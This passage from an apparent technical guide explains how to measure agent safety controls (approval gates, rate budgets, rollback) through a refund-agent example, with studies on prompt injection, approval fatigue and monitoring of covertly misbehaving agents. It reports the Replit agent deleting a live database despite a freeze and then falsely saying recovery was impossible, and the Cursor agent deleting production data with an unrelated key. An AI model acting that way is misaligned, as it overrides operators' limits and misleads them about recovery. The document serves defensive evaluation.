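The gate stops 54 of the 100 wrong payments, and the shop makes the other 46. "A person approves refunds" is true, but it suggests that the gate stops every wrong payment, which would be an effectiveness of 1. Even a flawless test of the software would leave the effectiveness at 0.54, because enforcement is already perfect in this example.

The shop needs separate evidence for each number. It can estimate coverage by listing every way the agent can give away money, enforcement by running the tests described above, and detection by planting wrong refunds. If staff did no better than Anthropic's testers, detection would fall to 0.136 and effectiveness to 0.12. If staff caught 60% of wrong refunds but the software still issued half of the refunds they refused, effectiveness would be 0.27. Because the number of planted refunds is small, detection could be anywhere between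 39% and 78%, which would put effectiveness between 0.35 and 0.70 even if the other two values are exact.

The formula works for honest mistakes as long as their proportions stay the same. An attacker who discovers that store credit needs no approval will ask only for store credit, so the gate will cover none of that attacker's requests. The shop therefore needs separate estimates for honest mistakes and for a determined attacker, as it does for the input guard.

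### Are gates theatre?

Critics say that many approval gates exist for show. Jarmak cites a 2022 review in which Green compared 41 government policies that rely on human oversight with research on how people work with computers. Green concluded that people generally could not do what the policies asked. If so, naming an approver makes an organisation look careful without reducing the risk, and the approver takes the blame when something goes wrong. The 13.6% detection rate supports this criticism for routine prompts.

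Defenders of approval gates answer that organisations ask for too many approvals and display them badly. IMDA recommends saving approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that practitioners want important actions to be easier to review without constant interruptions. They also care whether an action matches what they asked for and whether they can undo it, and a prompt that offers only "allow" or "deny" doesn't show either.

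Some evidence supports asking users for approval less often. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The same users evidently push back on some requests, though they may often reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than because they spotted a danger. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also cites a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues on agents that misbehave covertly. When people reviewed only the cases an automated monitor had flagged, the detection rate rose by about 15%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

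But asking for approval less often won't be enough. Even early in a session, before fatigue could build up, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Removing requests also reduces coverage. If the shop held fewer refunds and coverage fell from 0.9 to 0.6 while detection rose from 0.6 to 0.9, effectiveness would still be 0.54.

A simulation by Kodathala and colleagues shows the same trade-off. They assumed that each prompt in a session makes the next approval more likely. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the software asked about everything and 62% when it asked about nothing. Asking only about amounts and new payees gave 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the three policies changed with how strong this fatigue was assumed to be, so an operator can't use the figures to decide how many prompts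 to use.

"Always allow" buttons have a similar drawback. In another of their simulations, letting approvers allow similar actions in future cut one kind of attack from 20% to zero when the approver was fairly attentive, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one careless click also approved later actions. A reviewer who sees only rare problems may also lose touch with what normal work looks like. Planted cases can provide some practice as well as a measurement.

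The evidence for clearer displays is stronger, but it comes from language models acting as approvers. Kodathala and colleagues showed 15 current models 23 harmful requests, once as the agent's own description and once as a card that trusted code had built from the actual call. The models refused 30% of the requests when they read the description and 98% when they read the card. In one case, the agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss, but the call included a second recipient that the description left out. All 15 models approved the email when they read the description and refused it when they read the card.

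The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they read the description. Most of these refusals concerned placeholder text that stood in for real documents, and excluding those, the rate would have been about 2%. A real shop might have a similar problem if the card displayed internal codes that staff did not recognise.

It is unknown whether people would benefit as much. In simulations where the agent lied about its action, 54% of attacks succeeded when the approver saw only the agent's description, and 3% succeeded when an ideal approver compared the trusted card with the task. The card did not help a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. When the researchers removed the explanation, the success rate fell to 5%. A shop that builds such a card should leave out the agent's argument for the refund, at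 least until a test with its own staff shows that the argument does no harm.

Research on other kinds of AI advice suggests another change. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. At the shop, the employee could see the order, the price and the complaint, then enter the amount owed before seeing the agent's figure. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it suits a few large refunds better than every small one.

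The rating should also include the staff time that human review takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The first system needed about a third more review, which an operator who compared only accuracy would have missed.

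Anthropic delegates most approvals to its classifier. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

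For a rating, a classifier that replaces the reviewer is a different control from an approval gate, and recording it as "a person approves" would be false. If the shop used both and staff saw only the refunds that the classifier allowed, the shop would have to plant bad refunds that the classifier misses to measure what its staff add. In Anthropic's experiment, that figure was 5%.

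## Rate budgets

Unlike an approval gate, a rate budget limits losses even when nobody recognises a bad refund. How much harm it prevents depends on what it counts.

### What each kind of limit bounds

Operators can limit an agent's steps, running time, tokens, spending and consequential actions, such as refunds or deletions. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and model providers charge for them.

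| Limit on | Harm it bounds | Harm it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a run | Endless loops | Expensive steps, and damage in the first few |
| Running time | A stuck agent that nobody is watching | Fast damage, such as a database deleted in seconds |
| Tokens | Most of the bill for the model | Charges for paid tools, and damage from any one action |
| Spending | The operator's whole bill for running the agent | Damage that costs little to cause |
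| Consequential actions | The number of refunds, emails or deletions | The size of each one |

A token limit caps what the operator spends on tokens, but it does little to stop a single bad action. The shop's agent might use a few cents' worth of tokens to read a hostile email and pay out $100. The limit also doesn't cap charges for tool calls, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds to the price of all the tokens when calculating the cost of a task.

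Some operators rely on step limits to control spending, but step limits do this badly. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested the step limits of three agent frameworks on a task that made the agent keep retrying, and compared the spending with a cap of $0.0054. With GPT-4o-mini, average spending was between 32% and 118% of the cap, depending on the framework. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the same step limits, it was between 881% and 1,395%.

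Steps also become more expensive during a run, because many harnesses send the model the whole conversation again at every call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the first call contains P tokens and each tool result adds T more, the model reads this many tokens over N calls:

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

If an agent starts with a 1,000-token prompt and each call adds 500 tokens that every later call rereads, 20 calls read 115,000 tokens and 40 calls read 430,000. A malicious tool that returns 5,000 tokens each time would raise the total for 20 calls to 970,000 without adding a step. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, therefore keep a ledger of tokens and set separate limits on the number of calls, their duration and the size of tool results.

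### The token bucket

A limit on actions also needs a period. The shop allows 40 refunds a day, so an attacker can take all 40 in the first minute and leave honest customers with none. If the count restarts at midnight, the attacker can take 40 just before midnight and another 40 just after.

The token bucket is a common way to spread actions out. As *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) describes it, each user has a bucket that starts full and refills at a steady rate up to its capacity. Every request takes a token, or several if the action is resource-intensive, and the software refuses the request if too few remain. These tokens are permits, not the tokens that a model reads.

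Suppose the bucket holds b permits and gains r a minute. Over any t minutes, it starts with at most b and gains at most r × t, so the number of actions that pass is at most

b + r × t

If the shop replaced its daily limit with a bucket that holds ten refunds and refills at two a minute, an attack that went unnoticed for 30 minutes could draw 10 + 2 × 30 = 70 refunds. At $100 each, those refunds would total at most $7,000 before the shop recovered any of the money.

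The bound keeps growing until someone notices. Over a full day, this bucket would allow 2,890 refunds, far more than the 30 the shop normally pays. A refill of two permits an hour would still allow a burst of ten, but it would cap the half-hour loss at 11 refunds, or $1,100. The shop could also keep its limit of 40 a day, since the two limits protect against different things. It could also require one permit per dollar, which would limit the total amount refunded instead of the number of refunds.

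### Documented overruns

There are few reliable accounts of runaway agents, and the best-documented ones involve modest sums. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from public reports about 21 agent projects. The largest loss was about $2,150, and it dominates the total. Because Khan searched for reports about costs, the collection shows that overruns recur across projects but not how common they are.

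In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) reports that his coding agent got into a loop while he was travelling. OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of just under $500. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, lost the $1,000 in a weekend. Both men had prepaid balances that refilled automatically, so the balances didn't limit their spending.

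The larger figures rest on weaker evidence. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. An accounting agent repeatedly tried to fix a corrupted value and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, with no attacker involved. At the average price of those calls, a bucket of 100 calls refilled at ten a minute would have limited the bill to about $2,300. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* repeats an Axios report about an unnamed company that had set no usage limits. That case concerns employees' use of AI in general, and nobody can check it without the company's name.

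All these figures are bills for running AI systems. None of them shows how much a limit on refunds or deletions would have saved.

### How a configured budget fails to bind

A budget can be in the settings, and even refuse some requests, but still let the agent do far more than intended. One common mistake is to count per agent. If the shop runs five agents in parallel and each has its own bucket of ten refunds, refilled at two a minute, an attacker can draw 350 refunds worth $35,000 in half an hour. One bucket for the payment account would limit the loss to $7,000, however many agents there were.

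Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, measured how total approvals grew with the number of agents in a system that checks agents' requests before they run. Each agent got two approvals before the system intervened, so N agents got 2N. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) avoids this problem by attaching the budget to the owner's credentials, so an agent shares its allowance with any sub-agents it starts. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) describes a limit that counts requests for each combination of access key and network address, so an agent running on two machines with different addresses would have two allowances.

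Parallel calls can also exceed a limit enforced by a shared counter. Suppose the shop's bucket has one permit left when five requests arrive together. If the software checks the balance before the payment but subtracts the permit only afterward, all five pass. Khan reproduced this race with three parallel model calls. The cap was 60 thousandths of a cent and each call cost 23, so the three spent 69. Spending exceeded the cap in all 30 trials with the unprotected counter. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the fault but don't measure how often it would occur in practice.

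The remedy is to check the budget and subtract from it in one step that no other request can interrupt. Khan did this with a lock on the counter and reserved a cautious estimate of each call's cost before making it. The cap of 60 then held in all 30 trials, but only one call ran in each. Two calls would have fitted at their actual cost, but the estimate was 31 for each, so reserving both would have exceeded the cap.

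Other products check spending only after a call has finished. In Khan's comparison, average spending with two such tools reached 105% to 168% of the cap, because each tool allowed the call that exceeded the cap and refused the next. The excess is small when calls are small, but one incident in Khan's collection involved a single call of up to two million tokens.

If each retry or sub-agent gets a fresh allowance, the budget limits each attempt but not the whole job. Khan's wider list of 110 entries, which includes known gaps and feature requests, has 27 about retry loops and 11 about delegation to sub-agents. These counts are rough, since two raters agreed only moderately on the categories. The design by Chen and colleagues gives each part of a task one allowance, which a retry, restart or change of name does not renew. Recovery after a failure draws on a separate pool that never refills.

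With refunds, a retry can also pay the customer twice if the first payment went through but the confirmation was lost. *OpenPort Protocol* recommends that a retry reuse the original request's identifier, so the receiving system can detect the repeat.

Operators may also mistake an alert for a stop. *SPOQ* (2026), a method for coordinating coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, slower operation at 90% and a halt at 100%, but only the halt caps spending. In one of its case studies, a runaway agent used about $15 in tokens before anyone detected it. A budget alert emailed at night or over a weekend may go unread until someone returns to work.

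A limit is weaker still if the agent can change it. A coding agent with permission to edit its own settings file could raise its budget while fixing an error, without hostile intent. Chen and colleagues keep the ledger outside the agent's control and route every model and tool call through a gateway that holds the credentials. Khan considers caps enforced by the model provider stronger than any in the operator's own code, because the operator's code cannot bypass them. But a provider's cap usually covers a whole account and cannot count spending with other providers.

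Even a counter that works correctly misses actions taken by a route it doesn't monitor. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 offered several routes to similar actions, so a control on one route might not cover the others. At the shop, a refund budget would not count store credits, just as the approval gate does not check them.

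Many projects may have no budget. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of software that connects agents to tools and found a cost safeguard in the code of only 71. That figure probably understates protection, because operators can set limits elsewhere, such as in the agent's harness or the provider's account settings.

### Budgets that respond to behaviour

Fixed caps can also stop useful work. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, agents completed 13 of 24 tasks with a fixed cap of $0.10, and 22 under a policy that authorised further spending as the task progressed.

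A budget can also become stricter in response to an agent's behavior. In Fernandez's protocol, three refusals within ten minutes trigger a cooldown, during which the system blocks all the agent's requests. The protocol also raises an agent's risk score when it repeats the same kind of request. Fernandez tested this with 500 requests that were each acceptable on their own. A version that judged each request in isolation approved all 500, while the version that took earlier requests into account approved two, referred others to a person and then refused the rest.

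Cooldowns can block legitimate requests. In Fernandez's demonstration with a real model, planted instructions led the agent to request two transfers to an attacker, and the system refused both. It then refused a legitimate $50 transfer because the demonstration put all transfers in the highest risk class. This third refusal locked the agent for 300 seconds. An attacker could use such locks to stop the shop from refunding any honest customer, by sending three emails that provoke refusals and three more each time the lock ends.

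*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a gentler response for agents that ask for extra permissions. Every earlier request, including refused ones, makes the next more expensive, by a factor of

h = 1 + λ × Σ 2^(−a/T)

where a is the age of each earlier request, T is the time in which its effect halves, and λ sets the strength. With λ = 0.5 and T = 10 minutes, three requests made a moment ago raise the price to 2.5 times the normal level. Ten minutes later, it has fallen to 1.75 times. A burst quickly uses up the budget, but the agent can resume work without waiting for a lock to end.

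Neither design helps much against a patient attacker. Someone who requests plausible $50 refunds at a normal pace may never trigger a refusal. Fernandez acknowledges that an attacker who knows the scoring formula can stay within it. The shop still needs a fixed limit for that case.

### Testing against someone else's records

To test a budget, the shop has to push the deployed system past its limit and count what got through, using the payment service's records instead of the agent's own counter.

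To test the bucket of ten with a refill of two a minute, the shop could open a test account at the payment service and have five agents request 200 refunds of $1 over ten minutes, many at the same instant. The service should list at most 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 refunds, and no more than 12 in any single minute. The total should also be close to 30, because a broken connection would keep it low even if the budget didn't work.

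The shop should then repeat the test while it restarts an agent, lets a payment time out, starts sub-agents and disconnects the database that stores the count. It should also have an agent try to raise its own limit and try to issue store credit instead of refunds.

To check a cap on model spending, the tester compares it with the provider's usage records or bill. Khan warns that the usual output limit doesn't cover hidden reasoning, which is billed on some models, and that a reply cancelled midway may never report its usage. A temporary low cap keeps the test cheap. Khan's live comparison of several frameworks cost about $0.18. Afterwards, someone has to restore the real cap and confirm that it is in place.

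The outside tester who checked the shop's daily limit requested 500 refunds, and the software refused 460. If those requests arrived one at a time, the test could not have revealed a race condition. The 92% effectiveness also depends on how many requests the tester sends. The same limit would refuse only 10 of 50 requests, or 20%, but more than 99% of 5,000. The shop's record should therefore state the limit, 40 refunds a day across all agents, and whether the test ran in parallel.

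## Rollback

A rate budget limits the damage but doesn't undo it. With the shop's bucket of ten refunds, refilled at two a minute, an attacker can still take $7,000 in half an hour. Switching the agent off then prevents further refunds, but the attacker keeps the $7,000. Recovering the money requires rollback, which an operator may lack even if its off switch works.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* lists the kill switch and rollback as separate controls. The kill switch stops the agent and saves its state, while rollback reverts the agent's changes and isolates it. Operators should normally stop the agent before rolling back, since a running agent can damage the restored records again.

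### Stopping everything the agent started

Work that an agent has started can continue after the agent is stopped. Lu points out that the agent may already have launched a program, delegated a task to another agent or scheduled an action for later. Instructions it saved in shared memory can still influence other agents. Stopping it can also trigger new activity, for instance if a program starts a task whenever the agent's regular signal fails to arrive. Stanford Law School adds that stopping an agent does not revoke any digital keys it has handed out.

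Lu's proposed remedy, coordinated shutdown, depends on a record of everything each agent has started or delegated, stored where no agent can edit it. A controller uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks, turn off schedules and revoke access. Before it stops the agent, it must disable any task that a missing signal would trigger. A separate verifier then looks for programs still running, tasks still waiting and access that still works. If the record has gaps, the controller may also have to interrupt unrelated work. Lu designed the method for laboratories that test AI systems and reports no trial of it.

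Suppose the shop's agent has passed 20 complaints to a second agent and scheduled ten refunds for the evening. After stopping the shop's agent, staff should try its old credentials at the payment service to confirm they no longer work. They should also watch the service's list of refunds until the next day, in case a scheduled payment still goes out. Lu recommends reviewing any saved state the agent will reuse before restarting it.

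### Which actions an operator can undo

According to *POLAR* (2026), researchers in automated planning call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. Few business actions meet that definition exactly, so a rating needs a middle category for actions that an operator can compensate for but not undo.

| Class | Examples | What remains after recovery |
|---|---|---|
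| Reversible: the operator can restore the earlier state | Editing a file that has a saved earlier version; requesting a refund that the bank has not settled | Usually nothing, unless someone has already relied on the wrong version |
| Compensable: a new action makes up for some or all of the harm | A settled refund; a hotel booking with a cancellation fee | Fees, delay and any money the recipient won't return |
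| Irreversible: no later action removes the harm | Sending customers' addresses to a stranger | The disclosure itself; the operator can only warn the customers |

How reversible an action is depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. A settled refund, for example, is irreversible in practice if the recipient was a thief who has emptied the account. Deleting a file is reversible only if a copy survives.

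*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also sorts actions by whether software can delay them. Its example is an agent that books a holiday. The agent can get a refund for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't unsend the confirmation email. It can, however, hold the email in a queue, where it does no harm, until every booking has succeeded.

### Ways to restore, withhold or compensate

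A snapshot is a copy of a system's whole state at one moment. Restoring it works even if nobody knows what the agent changed, but it also removes every legitimate change made since then. A snapshot covers only the systems included in it. For example, *ChronoMem* (2026) notes that the rewind function in Google's ADK applies to a single session and does not restore anything outside the agent. If a shop rewound its agent this way, the agent would lose its memory of the refunds, but the shop would not get the money back from the attacker.

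Version history stores each change separately, so an operator can return one file or record to an earlier version without changing the rest. *ChronoMem* does this for an agent's long-term memory. If a planted delivery note had misled the shop's agent since March, staff could restore the memory from before the note arrived, but they would then have to find the refunds the note had caused. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, concludes that actions can be traced to a memory only if the software recorded the link when the agent acted.

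A transaction groups several actions so that they take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines one for agents as a bounded piece of work that commits, or becomes final, only if it meets the required conditions. Otherwise the software rolls back its effects or compensates for them. Software can hold some actions until the commit and discard them if an earlier step fails. While an action is held, the agent has to continue without the real result. In *Atomix*, an agent that sends an email receives a notice that the email is queued.

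The last method is the compensating action, such as cancelling a booking or billing a customer for a mistaken refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) builds on sagas, a database technique from 1987 that splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with an action that reverses its effects. If the job fails, the software runs those actions in reverse order. To do this, it needs the operation that reverses each tool call and the inputs for that operation. For instance, cancelling a refund may require a payment number that appeared only in the payment service's reply.

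Compensation is harder when nobody knows whether the original action took effect. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't prove the action failed. If a shop requests a refund and the reply is lost, it may refund the customer twice by retrying, or leave a payment that nobody will cancel by assuming the request failed. It has to look up the refund at the payment service first.

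### What research systems have achieved

*Always-On Agents* describes rollback as the rarest capability among the systems it surveyed, and rollback of outside effects, such as payments and deletions, as rarer still. *POLAR* describes two of several recent designs that try to fill this gap. In SagaLLM, from 2025, a language model writes the compensating actions while it plans the job. STRATUS uses a separate undo agent, which keeps a list of executed actions and reverts a batch of them depending on a severity score.

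Other designs help an agent recover from its own failed attempts. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and its environment together, but keeps a memory of what went wrong so the agent doesn't repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also carries a lesson into the restored state. Its agent can request a rollback by giving a reason, but the request can't alter the environment. Keeping a lesson is risky after prompt injection, because a compromised agent could write the attacker's instruction into it.

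Restoring local files can be very fast. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials with scripted failures and no language model. It also counts the file differences that remain after a rollback and checks whether work can resume, which is useful because speed doesn't help if the wrong files are restored. The timing is little help in estimating how fast the shop could recover money, because cancelling a payment depends on another company.

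*Atomix* compares the methods more directly. Mohammadi and colleagues tested five reasons an agent's software should cancel an email, such as a failed tool or a timeout, with 100 trials for each.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No recovery method | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix: holding the email until commit | 0 |
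| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Compensation came too late for emails already sent, and retrying from a checkpoint (a saved state of the run) sent some emails again. Two other methods that held the email back also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. In a separate control test, every method delivered all 500 emails it was supposed to send.

For each cause, a method failed either every time or never. Compensation, for example, failed for four of the five causes, which accounts for its 400 failures in 500 cases. Atomix's zero failures are therefore closer to five successes in five situations than to 500 independent successes.

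In another test, the team gave an agent 30 retail customer-service tasks and made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%, a deliberately extreme rate. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 tasks (57%) without leftover effects or duplicates. With checkpoints and retries it completed 16, a difference that could easily be chance, and with each of the other six methods it completed at most 7%.

Atomix also depends on people classifying each tool correctly. In another test, misclassified tools let through 17 of 200 irreversible actions. Atomix also can't control actions that bypass it. If a transaction contains two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no software above the tools can prevent this, because the outside services would have to cooperate.

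### Measuring recovery

Rollback coverage is the share of an agent's harmful effects that the operator can reverse or compensate for, weighted by the harm each does if some do much more than others. The shop's cancellation function covers refunds, but not store credits or promises in emails.

A restore loses the work done between the last good copy and the damage, and the length of that period is the copy's age. If a shop copies its order database every night, it loses up to a day of work, and half a day on average. If a faulty agent corrupts a few records a day and nobody notices for two weeks, every copy from those two weeks contains errors, and a shop that keeps copies for only seven days has no good copy left.

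Time to restore is the time from the damage until the systems work again. It includes noticing the problem and reaching someone who can fix it, which may take far longer than copying the data. Correctness is how closely the restored state matches what it should be. To measure it, the operator needs records from outside the restored system, such as the payment service's list of refunds.

For money, the effect on the loss is simple:

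remaining loss = loss before recovery × (1 − share recovered)

Suppose staff notice the attack after half an hour, when the agent has paid 70 refunds of $100. They cancel 42 before the bank settles them, which recovers $4,200, or 60%, and cuts the loss from $7,000 to $2,800. If they had recovered the 95% that the payment service claims, the loss would have been $350.

The 60% applies to one kind of incident and one reaction time. If staff notice the next morning, the bank may already have settled every refund. Billing the recipients might then recover money from honest customers whom the agent overpaid, but an attacker is unlikely to pay.

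### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduces. Lemkin later tried the rollback, and it recovered the data. The agent's answer also contradicted Replit's own documentation, quoted by The Stack, which stated that a rollback includes database changes.

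An agent's answer about recovery is only a claim, because a model can write it without checking. Here the agent was wrongly pessimistic, and an operator who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding data that was still available. A false assurance that a backup exists would be worse. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a statement.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases does the most to prevent another deletion because it keeps the agent from reaching the live database.

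### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

The database that Cursor wiped in nine seconds belonged to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted it. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in a test environment on Friday, 24 April, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a unit of storage, using a digital key from an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete live data.

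In August 2025, Railway announced an undo function for this kind of mistake, telling customers that they could restore a deleted volume with one click within 48 hours (Railway, 2025). But the agent sent its command through Railway's API, the interface for programs, not through the dashboard that people use. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account, confirms that the API deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo the deletion.

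The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in that same volume, and quoted a warning from its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their reservations.

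Railway also kept copies at another site for disasters such as the loss of a data centre. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. Crane wrote that he had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Cooper said his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data was apparently restored in full.

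Both times are probably right. The technical restore took about half an hour, but PocketOS's customers waited well over a day, and most of that time passed before anyone used the existing copy.

Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour window. Abdelwahab says the company also delays deleting the backups.

### What a restore drill would have shown

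In a restore drill, an operator deliberately damages a system, usually a disposable copy, and then tries to recover it. PocketOS could have created a spare volume with some invented bookings, made a backup and deleted the volume through the API with the same key. It would have learned that the deletion was immediate, that the backup disappeared from view along with the volume, and that the key had excessive permissions. It could also have asked Railway to recover the spare volume, to find out whether an offsite copy was available, whom to contact and how long an answer took.

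A rollback drill through the dashboard would probably have succeeded and given PocketOS false confidence. The undo function worked for people who clicked a button, but it didn't cover the other route available to the agent. A drill should therefore use the agent's own credentials and test every interface they can reach.

One Railway customer had already discovered the gap by accident. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* after deleting the wrong volume through the API. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer had also asked about any copy from Railway's infrastructure, but the reply did not mention offsite backups. The API documentation warned that deletion was permanent, but only a drill would have tested the support process as well.

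If Lemkin had first tested Replit's rollback on a small trial database, he would have known whether it restored deleted data and could have ignored the agent's opinion.

The shop can test its rollback in a test account at the payment service. The agent pays 70 refunds over 30 minutes, and an employee who didn't build the system then tries to cancel them, using only the written instructions. The service's records show how much money the employee recovered and when. Because a test account may not imitate the bank's settlement times, the shop should also make a few small real refunds to its own staff and cancel them after different delays.

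For the order database, the shop should restore last night's copy into a separate environment, never over the live data, and compare a sample of orders with the payment service's list. If both drills succeed, the rating for rollback changes from claimed to tested for those two systems. The shop needs to repeat the drills whenever the provider changes how deletion works.

### How rollback can do harm

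Returning a system to an earlier state discards good changes along with bad ones. Replit's rollback includes the user's own edits and the conversation with the AI, according to a warning in its documentation quoted by The Stack. After PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy, customers who had joined since then no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks. The later recovery would have reduced that work, but PocketOS would then have had to merge anything entered during the weekend with the recovered data.

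The same mismatch can make an agent repeat an action. Suppose the shop's agent refunds $38 for the broken kettle at 10 a.m., and at noon staff restore the order database from 2 a.m. The database no longer lists the refund, though the customer has the money. If the customer's email returns to the queue, the agent may pay again. The checkpoint method in *Atomix* failed for a similar reason, because the software lost its record of an email that had already gone out. Staff should therefore add the day's refunds from the payment service's list to the restored database before they restart the agent.

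Restoring settings can also restore revoked permissions. If the shop revokes a stolen key at eleven and then restores its settings from a 2 a.m. copy, the key may work again. An employee who left that morning may also regain access. Kodathala and colleagues found in five agent frameworks that a one-time approval can become usable again after a restore. After restoring settings, the shop has to repeat every revocation made since the copy and test that the old keys fail.

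The agent's log belongs in a system that a restore doesn't touch. If the shop stores the log in the database being restored, the restore erases the record of the attack, and staff can no longer tell which refunds to cancel. Staff should also copy the damaged database before they overwrite it, because it may hold the only record of orders that honest customers placed that morning.

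## Calculating the risk that remains

A restore drill measures how much of a loss the shop can recover. Planted refunds measure how well the approval gate works, and hostile emails do the same for the input guard. To decide whether the agent is safe enough to run, the shop has to combine these figures into an estimate of how much it will lose.

### The refund agent over a year

Suppose attackers run ten campaigns a year against the shop, each with 20 planted emails. The shop now uses a guard that catches 95% of single attempts, so at least one email gets through in 64% of campaigns. The approval gate misses 46% of wrong payments. When both fail, the attacker takes the $7,000 that the rate budget allows in half an hour. The shop recovers 60% of it, so it loses $2,800.

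expected annual loss = campaigns × share that pass the guard × share the gate misses × loss per success

10 × 0.64 × 0.46 × $2,800 ≈ $8,200

If the gate is only claimed and the shop gives it no credit, the 0.46 becomes 1 and the estimate rises to about $17,900. If rollback is only claimed too, each success costs the full $7,000 and the estimate reaches $44,800.

The calculation assumes that staff make one decision per campaign, either stopping the whole attack or approving all of it. In practice, staff would review 70 refunds of $100 one by one. If they approved 46% of them, the average annual loss would still be $8,200, but the shop would lose money in every campaign that passed the guard.

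That result holds only if the attacker stops after 70 requests. If refused requests don't use up the rate budget, the attacker can keep asking until 70 refunds have gone through, after about 150 requests. The gate then only delays the loss, and the estimate returns to $17,900. But if staff switch the agent off at the first refusal and judge each refund independently, less than one refund per campaign gets through on average, and the annual loss is about $200. The estimate can therefore depend more on what staff do after a refusal than on how many bad refunds they spot.

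### How published methods count controls

The shop's formula does not include the verification state, so someone has to decide before calculating whether an untested gate counts. Published methods handle this differently.

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, maintains the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 2026. AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

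uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of ten scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for properties of the agent such as how freely it acts without a person, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps memories between sessions. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. Version 0.5 averaged the technical and agentic scores and multiplied the result by the threat multiplier, so a low agentic score could lower the score of a severe flaw. In version 0.8, the agentic part can only add to the technical score.

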